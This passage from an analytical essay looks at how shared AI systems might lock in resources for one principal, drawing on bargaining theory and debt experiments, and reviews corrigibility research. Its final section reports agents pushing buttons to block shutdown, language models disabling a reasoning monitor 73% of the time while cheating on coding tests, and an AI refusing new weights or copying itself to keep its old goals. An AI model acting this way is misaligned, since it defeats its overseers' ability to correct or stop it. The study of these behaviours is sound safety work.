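| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Some deal is always possible on these assumptions, but the stronger side will accept an even split only if its chance of winning is below about 92%. New information tends to move the odds away from even, so Forethought concludes that waiting to learn more is harmful on average.

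All of these gains come from the assumption about risk. If the two powers wanted as many units as possible, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 on average and they would have no reason to give it up. A government that wanted world dominance above all else might even prefer to gamble. The case for a deal between A and B is more robust because rushing destroys 20 units whatever they think about risk.

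Forethought also thinks a world with two powers would have more varied values, and more opportunity for trade between them, than a world with one. It discusses smaller deals between individuals too. People who are cautious about their future wealth could insure themselves with less cautious people, and others could bet on which moral views will stand up to long reflection.

A bargain between the principals would be hard to enforce. Once one side is confident of winning, it has a strong incentive to defect, and no higher authority can stop it. One remedy Forethought suggests is for the two powers to grow in step, monitor each other and retaliate against small breaches. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on similar monitoring in their nuclear arms treaties. Growing in step works only if no single betrayal can be decisive, so it would not help two gunslingers, whose duel can be settled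 by one shot. Forethought admits that one side might be able to build up the key technologies in secret.

A deal could also expire and be renegotiated. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign. But the stronger side would get better terms at each renegotiation, so both might race to become stronger as the date approached.

More ambitiously, each power could hand some authority to AI systems that would punish any breach, even one by their own builder. Or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the agreement. Such a force would itself be a shared AI, and both powers would have a very strong incentive to gain control of it. Forethought responds that a jointly designed AI could in principle be tamper-proof and have motives that are easy to verify, and it is on balance hopeful about enforcement. Relying on such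 an AI looks like the weakest step in the argument, because each power's future would depend on having checked the AI's motives correctly.

Forethought's main objection to early deals is that people will make them before they are wise enough. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. Forethought suggests precautions such as testing whether people understand a deal, capping the share of their future resources they can stake at perhaps 10%, and letting a later adjudicator cancel deals that were unwise from the start. But an adjudicator with that power might also release a winner from a sensible deal that the winner no longer likes.

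Private parties can often bargain where states cannot, because courts can enforce their agreements. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had rights to OpenAI's technology that excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft therefore stood to lose rights on a date its partner would choose. In October 2025 the two companies announced new terms. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, including models developed after AGI. As part of the deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and supported OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

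Microsoft could buy an extension because each company had something the other wanted at the time and could sue if the other broke the contract. But the agreement concerned rights to technology and did not decide whose interests an AI would serve. A court can tell whether Microsoft still has access to a model much more easily than whether a shared AI gave A's project the priority B had promised.

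## What laboratory experiments show

The simplest test of strategic lock-in would give some people secure control of a budget and others control they might lose, keep everything else the same, and compare what they do. The main experiments on public debt don't quite do this, because they vary the voting rule or how long voters stay in the game. Experiments on preventive war do vary how far power shifts, but their players fight over a prize instead of managing a budget.

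### A committee that can borrow

Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2020) tested the theory in *The Political Economy of Public Debt*. In their main sessions, 185 students from Caltech and Columbia worked in committees of five. Each committee had 150 points to spend in each of two periods, and in the first it could borrow from the second or save for it. Every member submitted a budget that divided the points between payments to individual members and a project that benefited all five. The computer picked one budget at random, and if too few members voted for it, the committee tried again. In the second period the project became either much more or much less valuable, so an efficient committee would save at least 6 points in case it became more valuable.

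In theory, the proposer gives points to just enough members to pass the budget and nothing to anyone else. If a budget needs votes from three of the five members, each borrowed point is worth a third of a point to each of the three in the coalition. Repaying it leaves one point less to hand out in the second period, but each of them expects to lose only a fifth of a point, since any of the five might be in the next coalition. Borrowing therefore looks worthwhile to the coalition, unless the project is likely to become valuable. In that case, repayment takes points away from the project, which leaves everyone worse off.

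The members have identical tastes and disagree only about who should get the money. The experiment is therefore closer to Alesina and Tabellini's model than to Persson and Svensson's, in which parties disagree about how much to spend.

| Votes needed out of five | Chance that a coalition member misses the next coalition, in theory | Predicted debt | Average debt | Committees that borrowed the maximum | Budgets that passed when put to a vote |
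|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 140 | 99 | 52% | 89% |
| 3 | 40% | 121 | 13 | 8% | 75% |
| 4 | 20% | 81 | −3 | 1% | 56% |

As predicted, debt fell as the required majority rose, but it was always well below the predicted level, partly because many players balanced the budget. When three votes were needed, 68% of proposals spent exactly 150 points. Voters passed 86% of these proposals, compared with 62% of those that borrowed and 39% of those that saved.

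In some committees, practice weakened the habit of balancing the budget. Under the two-vote rule, average debt rose from 54 in the first five matches to 114 in later ones, while under the three-vote rule it rose only from 9 to 14. This restraint might not carry over to a shared AI that holds a single stock of computing time. A balanced budget is an obvious choice when income arrives in equal instalments, but with a single stock there is no equally obvious point at which to stop spending.

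The players also looked ahead. When Battaglini and colleagues cut the chance of a valuable project from one in two to one in twelve, average debt under the three-vote rule rose from 13 to 58.

The other surprise was that committees that needed four votes rejected nearly half of their budgets, when in theory every budget passes at once. These committees lost only time from the delay, so the experiment doesn't show whether delay would cancel out the benefit of lower debt.

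The voting rule affects a coalition member's chance of losing influence, as the second column of the table shows. But requiring more votes also forces the proposer to satisfy more people today, which reduces debt by itself, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

In later sessions, Battaglini and colleagues let the first proposer set the policy for both periods, so a winning coalition no longer risked losing control. They report results from 30 Caltech students who played under the three-vote rule. These committees had average savings of 81, compared with an average debt of 13 in the earlier sessions.

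This looks like a huge effect of security, but the change in debt is not a good test of the theory. A coalition that controls both periods does not care when it pays itself. By a short calculation from the experiment's payoffs, anything from savings of about 130 to debt of about 94 would fit the theory. (The study's appendix gives 12.8 instead of 130, which is apparently a misprint.)

A better test compares what an extra point spent on the project would be worth in each period. A secure coalition should make the two values equal. An insecure one should underfund the second-period project, so that an extra point would be worth more there. Under the three-vote rule without commitment, the values were 7.4 in the first period and 8.7 in the second, a difference that was statistically significant on one standard test but not on another. With commitment, the median difference was almost zero.

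The theory predicts this, but the evidence is fairly weak because the gap was small to begin with. The commitment sessions also took place almost three years after the last comparison session, so students were not randomly assigned between the two groups. And every commitment session used the three-vote rule.

In all these sessions the computer took repayment out of the second budget, so nobody could default. *Coordinating intergenerational redistribution and the repayment of public debt* tests whether successors would choose to repay. In its model, an older generation can spread its bond holdings in a way that divides the young and leaves a majority in favour of repayment. Players often coordinated on this, which supports the idea that an incumbent can get successors to repay debt by choosing who owns it.

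### Voters who leave the game

In *Understanding the Emergence of Public Debt*, Fochmann, Sadrieh and Weimann (2014) studied voters who leave the game and are replaced. Their main treatments involved 275 people, mostly economics students, in groups of three. Each member received 100 cents per period. The group first voted on how much to spend on a public good, which returned half a cent to each member for every cent spent. It then voted on a tax to pay for the good, and any shortfall became debt.

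Debt of up to 300 cents was safe, but debt above that carried a growing risk of a crisis. In a crisis, the group had to pay extra taxes and go without the public good until its debt was back to 300 cents. Players who left kept their earnings and owed nothing.

Groups whose members stayed for all 30 periods had an average debt of 122 cents and never had a crisis. Average debt was 385 cents when three generations followed one another, each staying for 10 periods. It was highest, at 455 cents, in groups whose generations overlapped and whose voters each left at a random time after 5 to 14 periods. Those groups spent about 7 of the 30 periods paying crisis taxes.

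Fochmann and colleagues concluded that people borrowed heavily because they could pass the burden to later generations. But in the follow-up study, *The two sides of public debt* (Fochmann, Sachs and colleagues, 2018), a control group that played for only 10 periods and had no successors borrowed about as much as groups that did have them. In both cases, debt rose sharply just before the end.

The players borrowed because they would be gone before the costs arrived. This borrowing can't be strategic lock-in, since they had no successors to bind. If anything, voters in their last period wanted to borrow slightly less when another generation would follow.

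The overlapping groups provide some evidence that voters are more willing to borrow when they are more likely to lose their vote. A voter could not leave in the first four periods and had a 10% chance of leaving after the fifth, and that chance rose by 10 percentage points each period afterward. Voters in their fifth period or later wanted a larger public good than newer voters did, but proposed an average tax of 58 cents, compared with 78 cents for newer voters.

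But these voters lost their whole stake in the group along with their vote. Ash will still own part of the building plot when its weight falls to 0.3, and will still care what the AI builds there. The experiment is a better guide to a principal who expects to leave a shared AI altogether, such as a firm selling its stake.

Fochmann and colleagues also tried a debt ceiling of 300 cents, which a majority could lift at the start of any period. When generations followed one another, average debt was 417 with the ceiling and 385 without it. When generations overlapped, it was 440 with the ceiling and 455 without it. The ceiling made little difference because groups lifted it almost every time it would have stopped them from borrowing.

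Every group voted to restore the ceiling when the second of three generations took over, and every group had voted to lift it again by the end of that generation's ten periods. In the overlapping groups, 74% of newer voters wanted to keep the ceiling, compared with 55% of those who might soon leave.

Requiring a unanimous vote to lift the ceiling did not help either, even though a single voter could then have kept it in place. Average debt was 389 with successive generations and 460 with overlapping ones. This may be partly because restoring the ceiling also required unanimity, so one voter could keep it off once a group had lifted it. Voters who were all about to leave also had little reason to disagree about lifting it.

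Fochmann and colleagues even replaced departing players with those players' friends, and average debt hardly changed. But each of these treatments had only four to eight independent groups, so a moderate effect of ceilings or friendship could have gone unnoticed. The evidence that voters lift a ceiling when it constrains them is stronger, because their votes were recorded directly.

### A rival who is about to get stronger

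*Preventive wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2023) reports experiments on a game in which a player knows that a rival is about to become stronger. The game is close to Fearon's account of why a declining state attacks. In the experiments, 470 students in Nanjing each played 20 rounds.

A round has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight costs each side 5 tokens and ends the round, and the winner takes all 20. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

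An early fight is therefore worth an average of 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so the declining player should always fight early, even though peace would save the two players 10 tokens.

The other treatments changed one feature of this game at a time.

| Treatment | Average value of an early fight to the declining player | Should the declining player fight early? | Rounds with an early fight |
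|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | yes | 57% |
| Smaller shift, from 70% to 30% | 9 | no | 41% |
| Rising player can make a binding promise | 11 | no | 44% |
| Players can chat first | 11 | yes | 29% |
| Same partner and role in every round | 11 | yes | 37% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | 15 | yes | 72% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | 7 | no | 27% |

A smaller shift in power reduced fighting by only 16 percentage points, whereas theory predicts a drop from 100% to zero. Fairness probably explains part of this gap. A first-stage offer of 10 tokens is half of the total, and many declining players seem to have accepted it as a fair split even though fighting was worth slightly more. When fighting was expensive, they often turned down offers of less than 10 that should have satisfied them. Rising players soon learned to offer all 10, and fights nearly disappeared in the later rounds.

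Binding promises helped less than expected. In 42% of rounds, the rising player promised less than the necessary 11 tokens across the two stages. The declining player fought in 60% of those rounds, compared with 32% when the promise was high enough. Rising players made these low promises even though they knew exactly what a fight was worth, unlike B in the earlier example, who might offer too little because it doesn't know what A would gain by committing.

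The ability to make binding promises also did not raise the rising players' earnings, which averaged 3.6 tokens with it and 3.7 without it. The declining players' earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens. If the same were true of a shared AI, B might have little interest in paying for a system that enforces its promises.

When promises were not binding, announcing a plan for the second stage had no detectable effect on fighting. The declining players were right to ignore these plans, since second-stage offers in the basic game averaged less than half a token. But chatting beforehand halved the number of fights, so some people will trust an unenforceable promise if they can talk about it first. Some pairs agreed to split the tokens equally in both stages. After a first-stage offer of 5, declining players who had chatted fought 31% of the time, compared with 66% in the basic game.

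This experiment comes closest to A's situation, but it does not isolate the risk of losing influence. The shift in power is certain in every treatment, and Abbink and colleagues made it smaller by lowering the declining player's current chance of winning, which also makes fighting less attractive in itself. The winner also takes everything from both stages, so a successful attack leaves no later decision for a successor to make and is more like removing a rival than leaving one with a debt. *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* (Dong and Huang, 2026) describes a planned follow-up in which the declining player can use sanctions to slow the shift.

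### An experiment that would isolate the motive

None of these experiments varies an incumbent's chance of losing influence while holding everything else constant, and none uses AI agents. Yang and colleagues tested language models but kept the users' priorities fixed.

An experiment with people could use the simple borrowing game from the discussion of strategic debt, in which each player values only their own project. The first player controls the first round and has a known chance P of controlling the second. Both players stay until the end, whoever is in control.

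The researchers would vary only P, and the first player should borrow more as P falls. In a second version, both players would earn the same amount from a single project. The first player would then have no strategic reason to borrow at any value of P, so any borrowing must have another cause, such as impatience or pleasure in being in charge.

To test a shared AI, researchers could have a language model manage the 100 units of computing time from the earlier example and tell it the chance that the weights will flip. If the model starts committing units to A once that chance passes 29%, it is behaving like a foreseeing planner. If it always waits, it is behaving like a non-foreseeing one. If it starts at around 17%, it is probably serving A alone. The researchers should also include a version in which uncommitted units lose value over time, to check that the model understands the payoffs.

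Next, the researchers would let A's representative, either a person or another model, lobby the AI. The most informative cases are those where the chance of a flip is between 17% and 29%, because only A then wants the units committed. If the AI waits when nobody lobbies it but commits the units when A lobbies, A's lobbying is the cause. The researchers could also tell A about the flip without telling the AI, to see how much A can achieve when the AI cannot foresee it.

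## What the records of real governments show

Real incumbents have more at stake than players in a laboratory, and their accounts are public. But researchers can't randomly assign the risk of losing office or observe what a government expects, so economists have looked for places where many similar governments face different risks. The most useful records come from local governments facing elections they might lose, and from councils about to merge with their neighbours, which resemble principals whose share of a common pool is about to shrink.

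### Swedish governments that expected to lose

Pettersson Lidbom studied 277 Swedish municipalities between 1974 and 1994. All of them voted every three years on the same day, under the same constitution, and had a legal right to borrow. This gives 1,939 election results, far more than any country's national politics could provide. Pettersson Lidbom dropped cases without a clear left-wing or right-wing majority, because it is hard to know what such governments wanted, and kept 1,628 observations.

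It is hard to measure how likely a government thought it was to lose. Pettersson Lidbom starts with the election result, coding 1 if the government lost power at the next election and 0 if it survived. This measure is crude because it treats a government that expected to win but narrowly lost as if it had been certain of defeat. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Borrowing may also win or lose votes, so causation could run the other way.

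The remedy is an instrument, something that affects debt only by changing the chance of defeat. Pettersson Lidbom uses the municipality itself, which in effect replaces each election result with the municipality's general tendency to vote out its governments. Power never changed hands in 117 municipalities, where incumbents averaged 62% of the vote. It changed at least three times in another 90, where incumbents averaged less than 54%.

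A single equation then tests both founding models of strategic debt:

debt = a + b·L + β₁·P + β₂·(L × P) + controls

L is 1 for a left-wing government and 0 for a right-wing one, and P is the chance of defeat. The effect of certain defeat is therefore β₁ on a right-wing government and β₁ + β₂ on a left-wing one. If every incumbent borrows when it expects to lose, as in the standard version of Alesina and Tabellini's model, β₁ is positive and β₂ is zero. If the right borrows and the left saves, as in Persson and Svensson's model, β₁ is positive and β₁ + β₂ is negative. The controls include inherited debt, about 70% of which carries over from one term to the next.

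| Change in debt per head if defeat is certain, in kronor | Using actual election results | Using the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing governments | +577 | +1,654 |
| Left-wing governments | −1,375 | −1,279 |

Average debt was 11,209 kronor per head, so the estimates in the last column amount to a rise of 15% and a fall of 11%. This supports Persson and Svensson. But few governments were close to certain of defeat. Left-wing incumbents lost 13% of their elections and right-wing ones 24%, so the typical response was much smaller. Even the full 1,654 kronor would not have constrained a successor much, since at an interest rate of 5% it would cost 83 kronor a year, about 0.1% of average income per head.

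The result is also a bit hard to explain, because the same two parties can never produce this pattern in the earlier tax example. The right borrows and the left saves only if incumbents on both sides are more stubborn than their challengers. That could happen across 277 municipalities if, for example, the right tends to win where its local politicians care most about low spending. Pettersson-Lidbom does not measure stubbornness, so this explanation is a guess.

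### Contested towns may be different

The instrument is valid only if municipalities where power often changes hands do not differ from politically safe ones in some other way that affects debt. Pettersson Lidbom tested for lasting differences between municipalities that the controls had missed and did not detect any (p = 0.25). This is mildly reassuring, although such a test can easily miss real differences.

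Many of the obvious objections also fail because any rival explanation has to push the two sides' borrowing in opposite directions. If contested towns were growing faster, for instance, governments on both sides would borrow more there.

Moderation could explain why debt rises under the right and falls under the left when a government might lose. Safe left-wing governments had about 1,100 kronor more debt per head than safe right-wing ones, and a government with a narrow majority may move towards the middle to win votes, even if it gives no thought to its successor. If moderation were the only cause, the two sides' debt levels should converge but not cross. In Pettersson Lidbom's estimates, however, the right has more debt than the left once the chance of defeat passes about 37%. But only the 90 towns where power changed at least three times in seven elections are beyond that point, and the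 crossing depends on fitting straight lines to the data, so I would not rule out moderation as a large part of the effect.

In the table, the instrument nearly triples the right-wing effect but hardly changes the left-wing one. Pettersson Lidbom attributes the increase to removing measurement error, but the same error should have shrunk the left-wing effect too. Perhaps left-wing governments that cut debt lost votes for it, which would exaggerate the left-wing estimate based on actual results. The instrument has some of the same problem, because each town's average includes the election in question. Using it also means assuming that a government in 1976 had a good idea of how its town would vote up to 1994.

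In a companion study, Pettersson Lidbom compares each town only with itself over time. In election years, debt rose by 6% to 7% under governments that went on to win, by 12% under right-wing governments that went on to lose, and by only 1.5% under left-wing governments that lost. This method removes the effect of fixed differences between towns, but it again relies on actual election results, so voters' reactions to the borrowing could explain part of the pattern. The two methods have different weaknesses but find effects in the same direction, which makes the finding fairly credible.

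Other evidence from the same towns fits. When power passed from left to right, spending fell by about 1.6% immediately and by about 12% in the long run, so the parties did disagree about how much to spend. Towns with frequent changes of power did not build up debt faster than the rest, as one would expect if one side's saving offset the other's borrowing.

### National budgets and Flemish towns

Studies of whole countries have mostly found no evidence of strategic debt. Pettersson Lidbom lists four earlier studies, on the United States and groups of rich countries, and none found systematic evidence of it. *Are Budget Deficits Used Strategically?* (Lambertini 2003) reports one of the most thorough attempts. Lambertini used Gallup polls to measure the prospects of the president's party in the United States from 1960 to 1995, and used economic conditions and each country's political history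 to estimate the chance of a change of government in sixteen rich countries from 1960 to 1992. Neither measure explained budget deficits. Democratic presidents seemed to save more when their prospects worsened, but this pattern faded once Lambertini allowed for periods when the other party controlled Congress.

These are weak tests. The American data cover only about nine presidential terms. Lambertini treats the share of people who do not support the incumbent as the probability of defeat, although a fall in support from 55% to 45% can turn a likely winner into a likely loser. Most importantly, Lambertini found no sign that left and right spent differently on defence or welfare. If the parties in these data disagreed little in practice, both models would predict very little strategic debt.

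The null results mean that any strategic borrowing is too small to stand out from the effects of recessions and interest rates. Lambertini concludes that it hardly justifies a constitutional balanced-budget rule.

The other studies reviewed in *Strategic use of debt in Flemish municipalities* (Goeminne and Smolders, 2009) reach conflicting results. A study of Britain by Lockwood and co-authors supports Persson and Svensson, while one of western Europe by Carmignani supports Alesina and Tabellini. Franzese's study of 21 countries found weak signs of the opposite of the Swedish pattern, with left-wing governments borrowing more and right-wing governments borrowing less when they were more likely to lose office. A model by Martimort predicts this, because in it a left-wing government borrows to make the country poorer, so that a right-wing successor has to redistribute more. Researchers have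 enough models to find one that fits almost any result.

Reviewers also disagree about what some studies found. Pettersson Lidbom counts Crain and Tollison's study of American states as a null result, while Goeminne and Smolders count it as support for Alesina and Tabellini. Crain and Tollison found that taxes and budget balances fluctuated more when a change of government was more likely. Bigger fluctuations are not the same as more debt, so Pettersson Lidbom's reading seems better.

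Goeminne and Smolders ran their own test on 294 Flemish municipalities, using the elections of 1988, 1994 and 2000. They forecast each government's vote from its previous vote, its taxes, its neighbours' taxes and spending, and a few other facts. The forecasts used only the previous year's figures, because councils had to agree the budget before the election year began. They are therefore closer to what a government could have known than the Swedish instrument is. The forecasts correlated at 0.62 with the actual results.

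Governments with a forecast below 50% did not change their debt differently from the others. Goeminne and Smolders also tried lower cut-offs, from 49% to 41%. At each one, poor prospects reduced left-wing governments' borrowing by between 56 and 107 euros per head relative to the rest. Right-wing and centrist governments showed no clear response. The results at the nine cut-offs are not independent, since they reuse many of the same governments, and only 32 governments had a forecast below 41%.

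Goeminne and Smolders suggest that saving is a safer strategy than borrowing. If a left-wing government saves and then wins, it can spend the money itself, but a right-wing government that borrows and then wins has to pay the interest and can't cut taxes as it had hoped.

*Staying in Power*, by Bonet-Morón, Ayala-García and Guerra-España, found that repeated victories by the same party affect municipal debt in Colombia. These are governments whose party has stayed in office, and they may behave differently from governments that expect to leave it.

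### Councils about to merge

In 1946 the Swedish parliament approved a detailed plan for merging small rural municipalities. The mergers took effect at the start of 1952 and cut their number from 2,284 to 823. By law, each new municipality took over the debts of the old ones. Until the mergers, the old councils could still borrow, and no rule required them to balance their budgets.

Jordahl and Liang (2006), in *Merged Municipalities, Higher Debt*, compared 1,980 municipalities that were going to merge with 300 that were not. On average, a merging municipality's partners together had 6.6 times its population, so its residents would repay only about 13% of whatever it borrowed. After adjusting for income, population and location, they estimate that the coming merger raised debt by 28.7 kronor per head between 1947 and 1951. This was about 14% of a year's municipal revenue, and enough to account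 for the whole rise in the merging municipalities' debt. In the published version (2010), they put the effect at 52% of new debt.

This result depends heavily on adjusting correctly for differences between the municipalities. Before the adjustments, debt rose more in the municipalities that were not merging, by 38 kronor per head compared with 28. That raw comparison is unfair because those municipalities were about four times as large and had higher revenues. When Jordahl and Liang instead matched similar municipalities with each other, their estimates ranged from 13 to 36 kronor, and most were not statistically significant.

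If councils borrowed because others would repay, those with the largest partners should have borrowed most. This follows from what economists call the law of 1/n, which says that a district paying one nth of the cost of its projects will want too many of them, and that the excess grows with n. Jordahl and Liang found no such pattern. They conclude that councils did take advantage of their neighbours, but without matching their borrowing to the share others would repay, perhaps because they borrowed for whatever projects they had ready.

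Their test may have missed the pattern because it assumes that borrowing rises in a straight line with the partners' relative population. The share of the debt that a council can pass on soon levels off as that population grows.

| Municipality's population | Partners' population relative to its own, on average | Share of new debt that the partners' residents would repay at that ratio |
|---|---|---|
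| Over 1,000 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 501 to 1,000 | 5.3 | 84% |
| Up to 500 | 14.8 | 94% |

A municipality whose partners are twenty times its size can pass on 95% of its debt, only slightly more than the 91% for one whose partners are ten times its size. The share varies much only among the larger municipalities, which is where Jordahl and Liang found some signs of the predicted pattern, though their estimates are imprecise.

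Björn Tyrefors Hinnerich studied the later Swedish mergers of 1969 to 1974 and found that councils making up a smaller part of the new municipality did borrow more. As Nakazawa (2013) explains, Hinnerich measured a council's incentive to borrow as one minus its share of the new population, which is the share of the debt that others repay. The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement between studies. But it is harder to be sure that the later mergers caused the borrowing, because many were voluntary at first and planners paid more attention to economics when drawing the map.

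Evidence from other countries mostly agrees with Hinnerich. Saarimaa and Tukiainen (2013), in *Common Pool Problems in Voluntary Municipal Mergers*, found that Finnish councils borrowed more and used up more of their cash when they could pass on more of the cost, even though they had chosen their merger partners. In Japan, which had a wave of mergers after 1999, the smaller partners also overspent most.

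How much councils overspend before a merger depends on the setting. Houlberg and Askim's *Regulating against freeriding* compares Norway's 2020 mergers with Denmark's 2007 mergers. The Danish government had restricted loans, investment, taxes and the use of spare cash beforehand, while Norway's had dropped a similar plan after protests. In the final year before merging, Norway's merging councils overspent by 254 euros more per head than Denmark's on running costs, and by 456 euros more on investment. The investment gap is nearly a third of what Norwegian councils normally invested. Denmark's merging councils did not spend noticeably more than other Danish councils, although they did borrow more and run down their cash.

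### Binding a successor or passing on the bill

A council that borrows before a merger may just want other people to pay, and may not care what its successor does. Suppose a village of 1,000 people is about to become part of a municipality that will have 5,000 people, all paying the same tax. A swimming hall would cost 100 and is worth 60 to the villagers. The village would never build it on its own, but it will borrow to build it just before the merger, because the villagers get the full benefit of 60 and repay only 20 of the loan.

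Suppose the village also wants a school, which is worth 130 to it and costs 100 now or 90 next year. If it were staying independent, it would wait and gain 40. But it uses strategic lock-in, as Ash did with the warehouse, and builds now because it expects the new council to build a school elsewhere.

A law that made each village repay its own old debts would separate the two motives. The village would give up the swimming hall but still build the school early, because it would gain 30 by doing so. Swedish law instead transferred all the old debts to the new municipality, so we cannot tell from the 1952 mergers how many councils were building projects like the school and how many were building projects like the swimming hall.

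The size of the partners does not show whether they borrow to share costs or because they expect to lose political power either, since a small village passes on more of the bill but also has fewer votes on the new council and so more reason to fear its decisions. In Finland, the pattern of borrowing fits cost-sharing better.

Askim, Houlberg and Klausen (2022), in *Fiscal easing in local governments facing potential merger*, found that Norwegian councils that did not want to merge loosened their budgets more than willing ones, and hid more of the loosening in overruns. Both groups can pass on costs equally well, so cost-sharing alone does not explain the difference. The unwilling councils may have expected to disagree with their new partners and rushed to get their own projects built, or they may simply have been angry.

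*Local government amalgamations and pre-merger overspending*, another study of Norway, found that large and small merger partners overspent equally on investment, and that small partners overspent more than large ones only on running costs. Spending on buildings should be a better sign of lock-in than spending on running costs, because a building outlasts the council that paid for it. But a large partner will usually dominate the new council and has little to fear from it, so fear of the new council is unlikely to explain most of the extra investment.

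The election studies are better evidence that governments try to influence their successors. A party that only wanted someone else to pay for its spending would borrow, whether it was on the left or the right. Swedish left-wing governments that were likely to lose instead left more money for their opponents. Persson and Svensson's model predicts this, though moderation could also explain it.

### From councils to a shared AI

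The merger studies are most relevant to the period before a shared AI starts work. Suppose five equal firms agree that in a year one AI will take over their combined budget and existing contracts. Until then, each firm can sign contracts and leave four-fifths of the cost to the others, and it may start doing so early. In Sweden the extra borrowing peaked in 1949, three years before the mergers, and about three-quarters of it came before the final year. In Norway the overspending was greatest in the final year. An audit that covered only the last few months would have caught a much larger share of the excess in Norway than in Sweden.

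Once the AI is running, its principals are more like parties that alternate in office. The Swedish left's behaviour suggests that a principal who is about to lose influence will sometimes want the AI to save resources. Suppose A and B both want the AI to spend some of its computing time on security checks, but A wants many more checks. If A expects B to take over, A might push for a large reserve of computing time, hoping that B will use part of it for checks. An auditor who looked only for empty reserves would miss this attempt to influence what the AI does under B.

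None of these governments acted through an agent that also had to weigh the interests of the government's rivals. Their records are evidence about what A's managers might push for, but they cannot show whether a planner with foresight would commit resources to A if nobody pushed for it.

These records are also a poor guide to how far A would go. In the simple borrowing game from the discussion of strategic debt, a government that is certain to lose spends all of the next term's income. The Swedish estimates are that certain defeat changes the stock of debt by 11% and 15%. But a principal that gets a shared AI to spend a common reserve needs no lenders and answers to no voters, so it may go further than these governments did.

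## Designing the AI so that it does not bind successors

No lender or voter will stop a shared AI from spending a common reserve, so its designers may want to build some restraint into the AI. They could remove the AI's own motive for lock-in, or penalize it whenever it closes off options, whatever the motive.

### A goal that accepts its own replacement

Forbidding an AI to refuse new weights is the obvious way to stop it from clinging to its current ones, but it can backfire. Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* gives the example of an agent on a grid that must cross a tile to reach its target. Crossing the tile may trigger a request to shut down, and a button off to one side blocks such requests. If the designer forbids the agent to refuse, it makes a detour to push the button. If the designer rewards it for shutting down, it goes back over the tile until it gets a request.

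Hudson instead rewrites the agent's goal in three steps:

1. Make the goal myopic. The agent gets its whole reward at the moment it picks an action, and the reward equals the total that it expects the action to earn under the original goal. It then gains nothing later from still having the same goal.
2. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost, and calculate the reward as if it had refused, even if it accepts. Pushing the button is now a waste of time, because the calculation already assumes that the agent will ignore the request.
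3. Add a small bonus for accepting.

The reward for an action a is therefore

Q(a, if the agent refuses updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates

where Q is the expected total under the original goal and δ is the bonus. Hudson proves that, under mild conditions, the agent performs as well as before until somebody sends an update.

The paper does not discuss shared AIs, but its method is easy to apply to the 100 units of computing time. Suppose A's weight is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.3, the AI foresees this, and the bonus is 1.

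| What the AI does with the units | Its response to the new weights | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them open | Refuses | 84 | 84 |
| Leaves them open | Accepts | 36 | 85 |
| Commits them to A | Refuses | 70 | 70 |
| Commits them to A | Accepts | 70 | 71 |

Under the original goal, the AI's best choice is to keep its old weights and leave the units open. If it cannot refuse the new weights, it commits all the units to A. After the transformation, its best choice is to accept the new weights and leave the units open, so it no longer has an incentive to freeze its weights or lock in A.

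The AI now chooses as a planner without foresight would, so it may also start projects that it later abandons, and A still has a reason to lobby it.

The method also covers only weight updates that arrive through designated channels and that the AI could refuse. If a contract automatically flips the weights on 1 January by a route the AI cannot refuse, the AI again compares 70 with 36 and commits the units. The principals would therefore have to send every revision through a designated channel, and somebody would have to decide who may use it. Hudson warns that updates could turn an AI away from a broadly beneficial goal towards "limited private interests". Giving a shared AI a working way to refuse Birch's new weights, and relying on a small bonus to keep it from refusing, also carries some risk.

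Hudson tested the method on two grids and three language models. On one grid, the agent had to cross two tiles that each shut it down 90% of the time unless it took countermeasures. Only one of the tiles was a designated shutdown channel. Agents with the transformed goal accepted the designated shutdown in about 90% of runs, or nearly every time they received the signal. Ordinary agents accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs, even when they earned a large reward for doing so. Agents that could not refuse usually pushed a button that blocked the signal.

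On the other grid, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update that would make them collect only ripe fruit. Agents that could not refuse updates mostly avoided the fruit that triggered them. A large reward for accepting the update worked about as well as the transformation, except that agents offered the reward sometimes ignored ripe fruit next to them and went looking for an update.

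The language models had to write code that could pass a set of tests only by cheating. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw they meant to cheat. Models that knew they could disable the monitor did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, but they still tried to cheat about 90% of the time. The transformation made them easier to stop but did not improve their behaviour beforehand. None of the experiments let an agent bind its successor by using up a resource or building something, so the result for the 100 units remains a prediction.

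An AI could also get round a change to its weights by creating a second AI with the old ones. Hudson extends the method to penalise this, but the proof assumes the designer already knows which actions create such agents.

### Charging the AI for lost options

As Hudson acknowledges, an agent that accepts every update can still do a lot of damage before anyone sends one. A shared AI might cause such damage because A's managers talked it into committing the units, or because nobody told it that Birch might want the plot. A penalty for closing off options applies in both cases.

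The idea comes from research on side effects, such as a robot that breaks a vase because the vase is in its way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the AI its usual reward for the task minus β·d, where

d = average over all states x of max(R(default, x) − R(now, x), 0)

R(s, x) measures how easily the AI can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the AI is already at x, shrinks by a fixed factor for each step needed to get there, and is 0 if the AI can never get there. The default is the state that would have resulted if the AI had done nothing. The AI is therefore penalized for every state it has made harder to reach, and β determines the size of the penalty.

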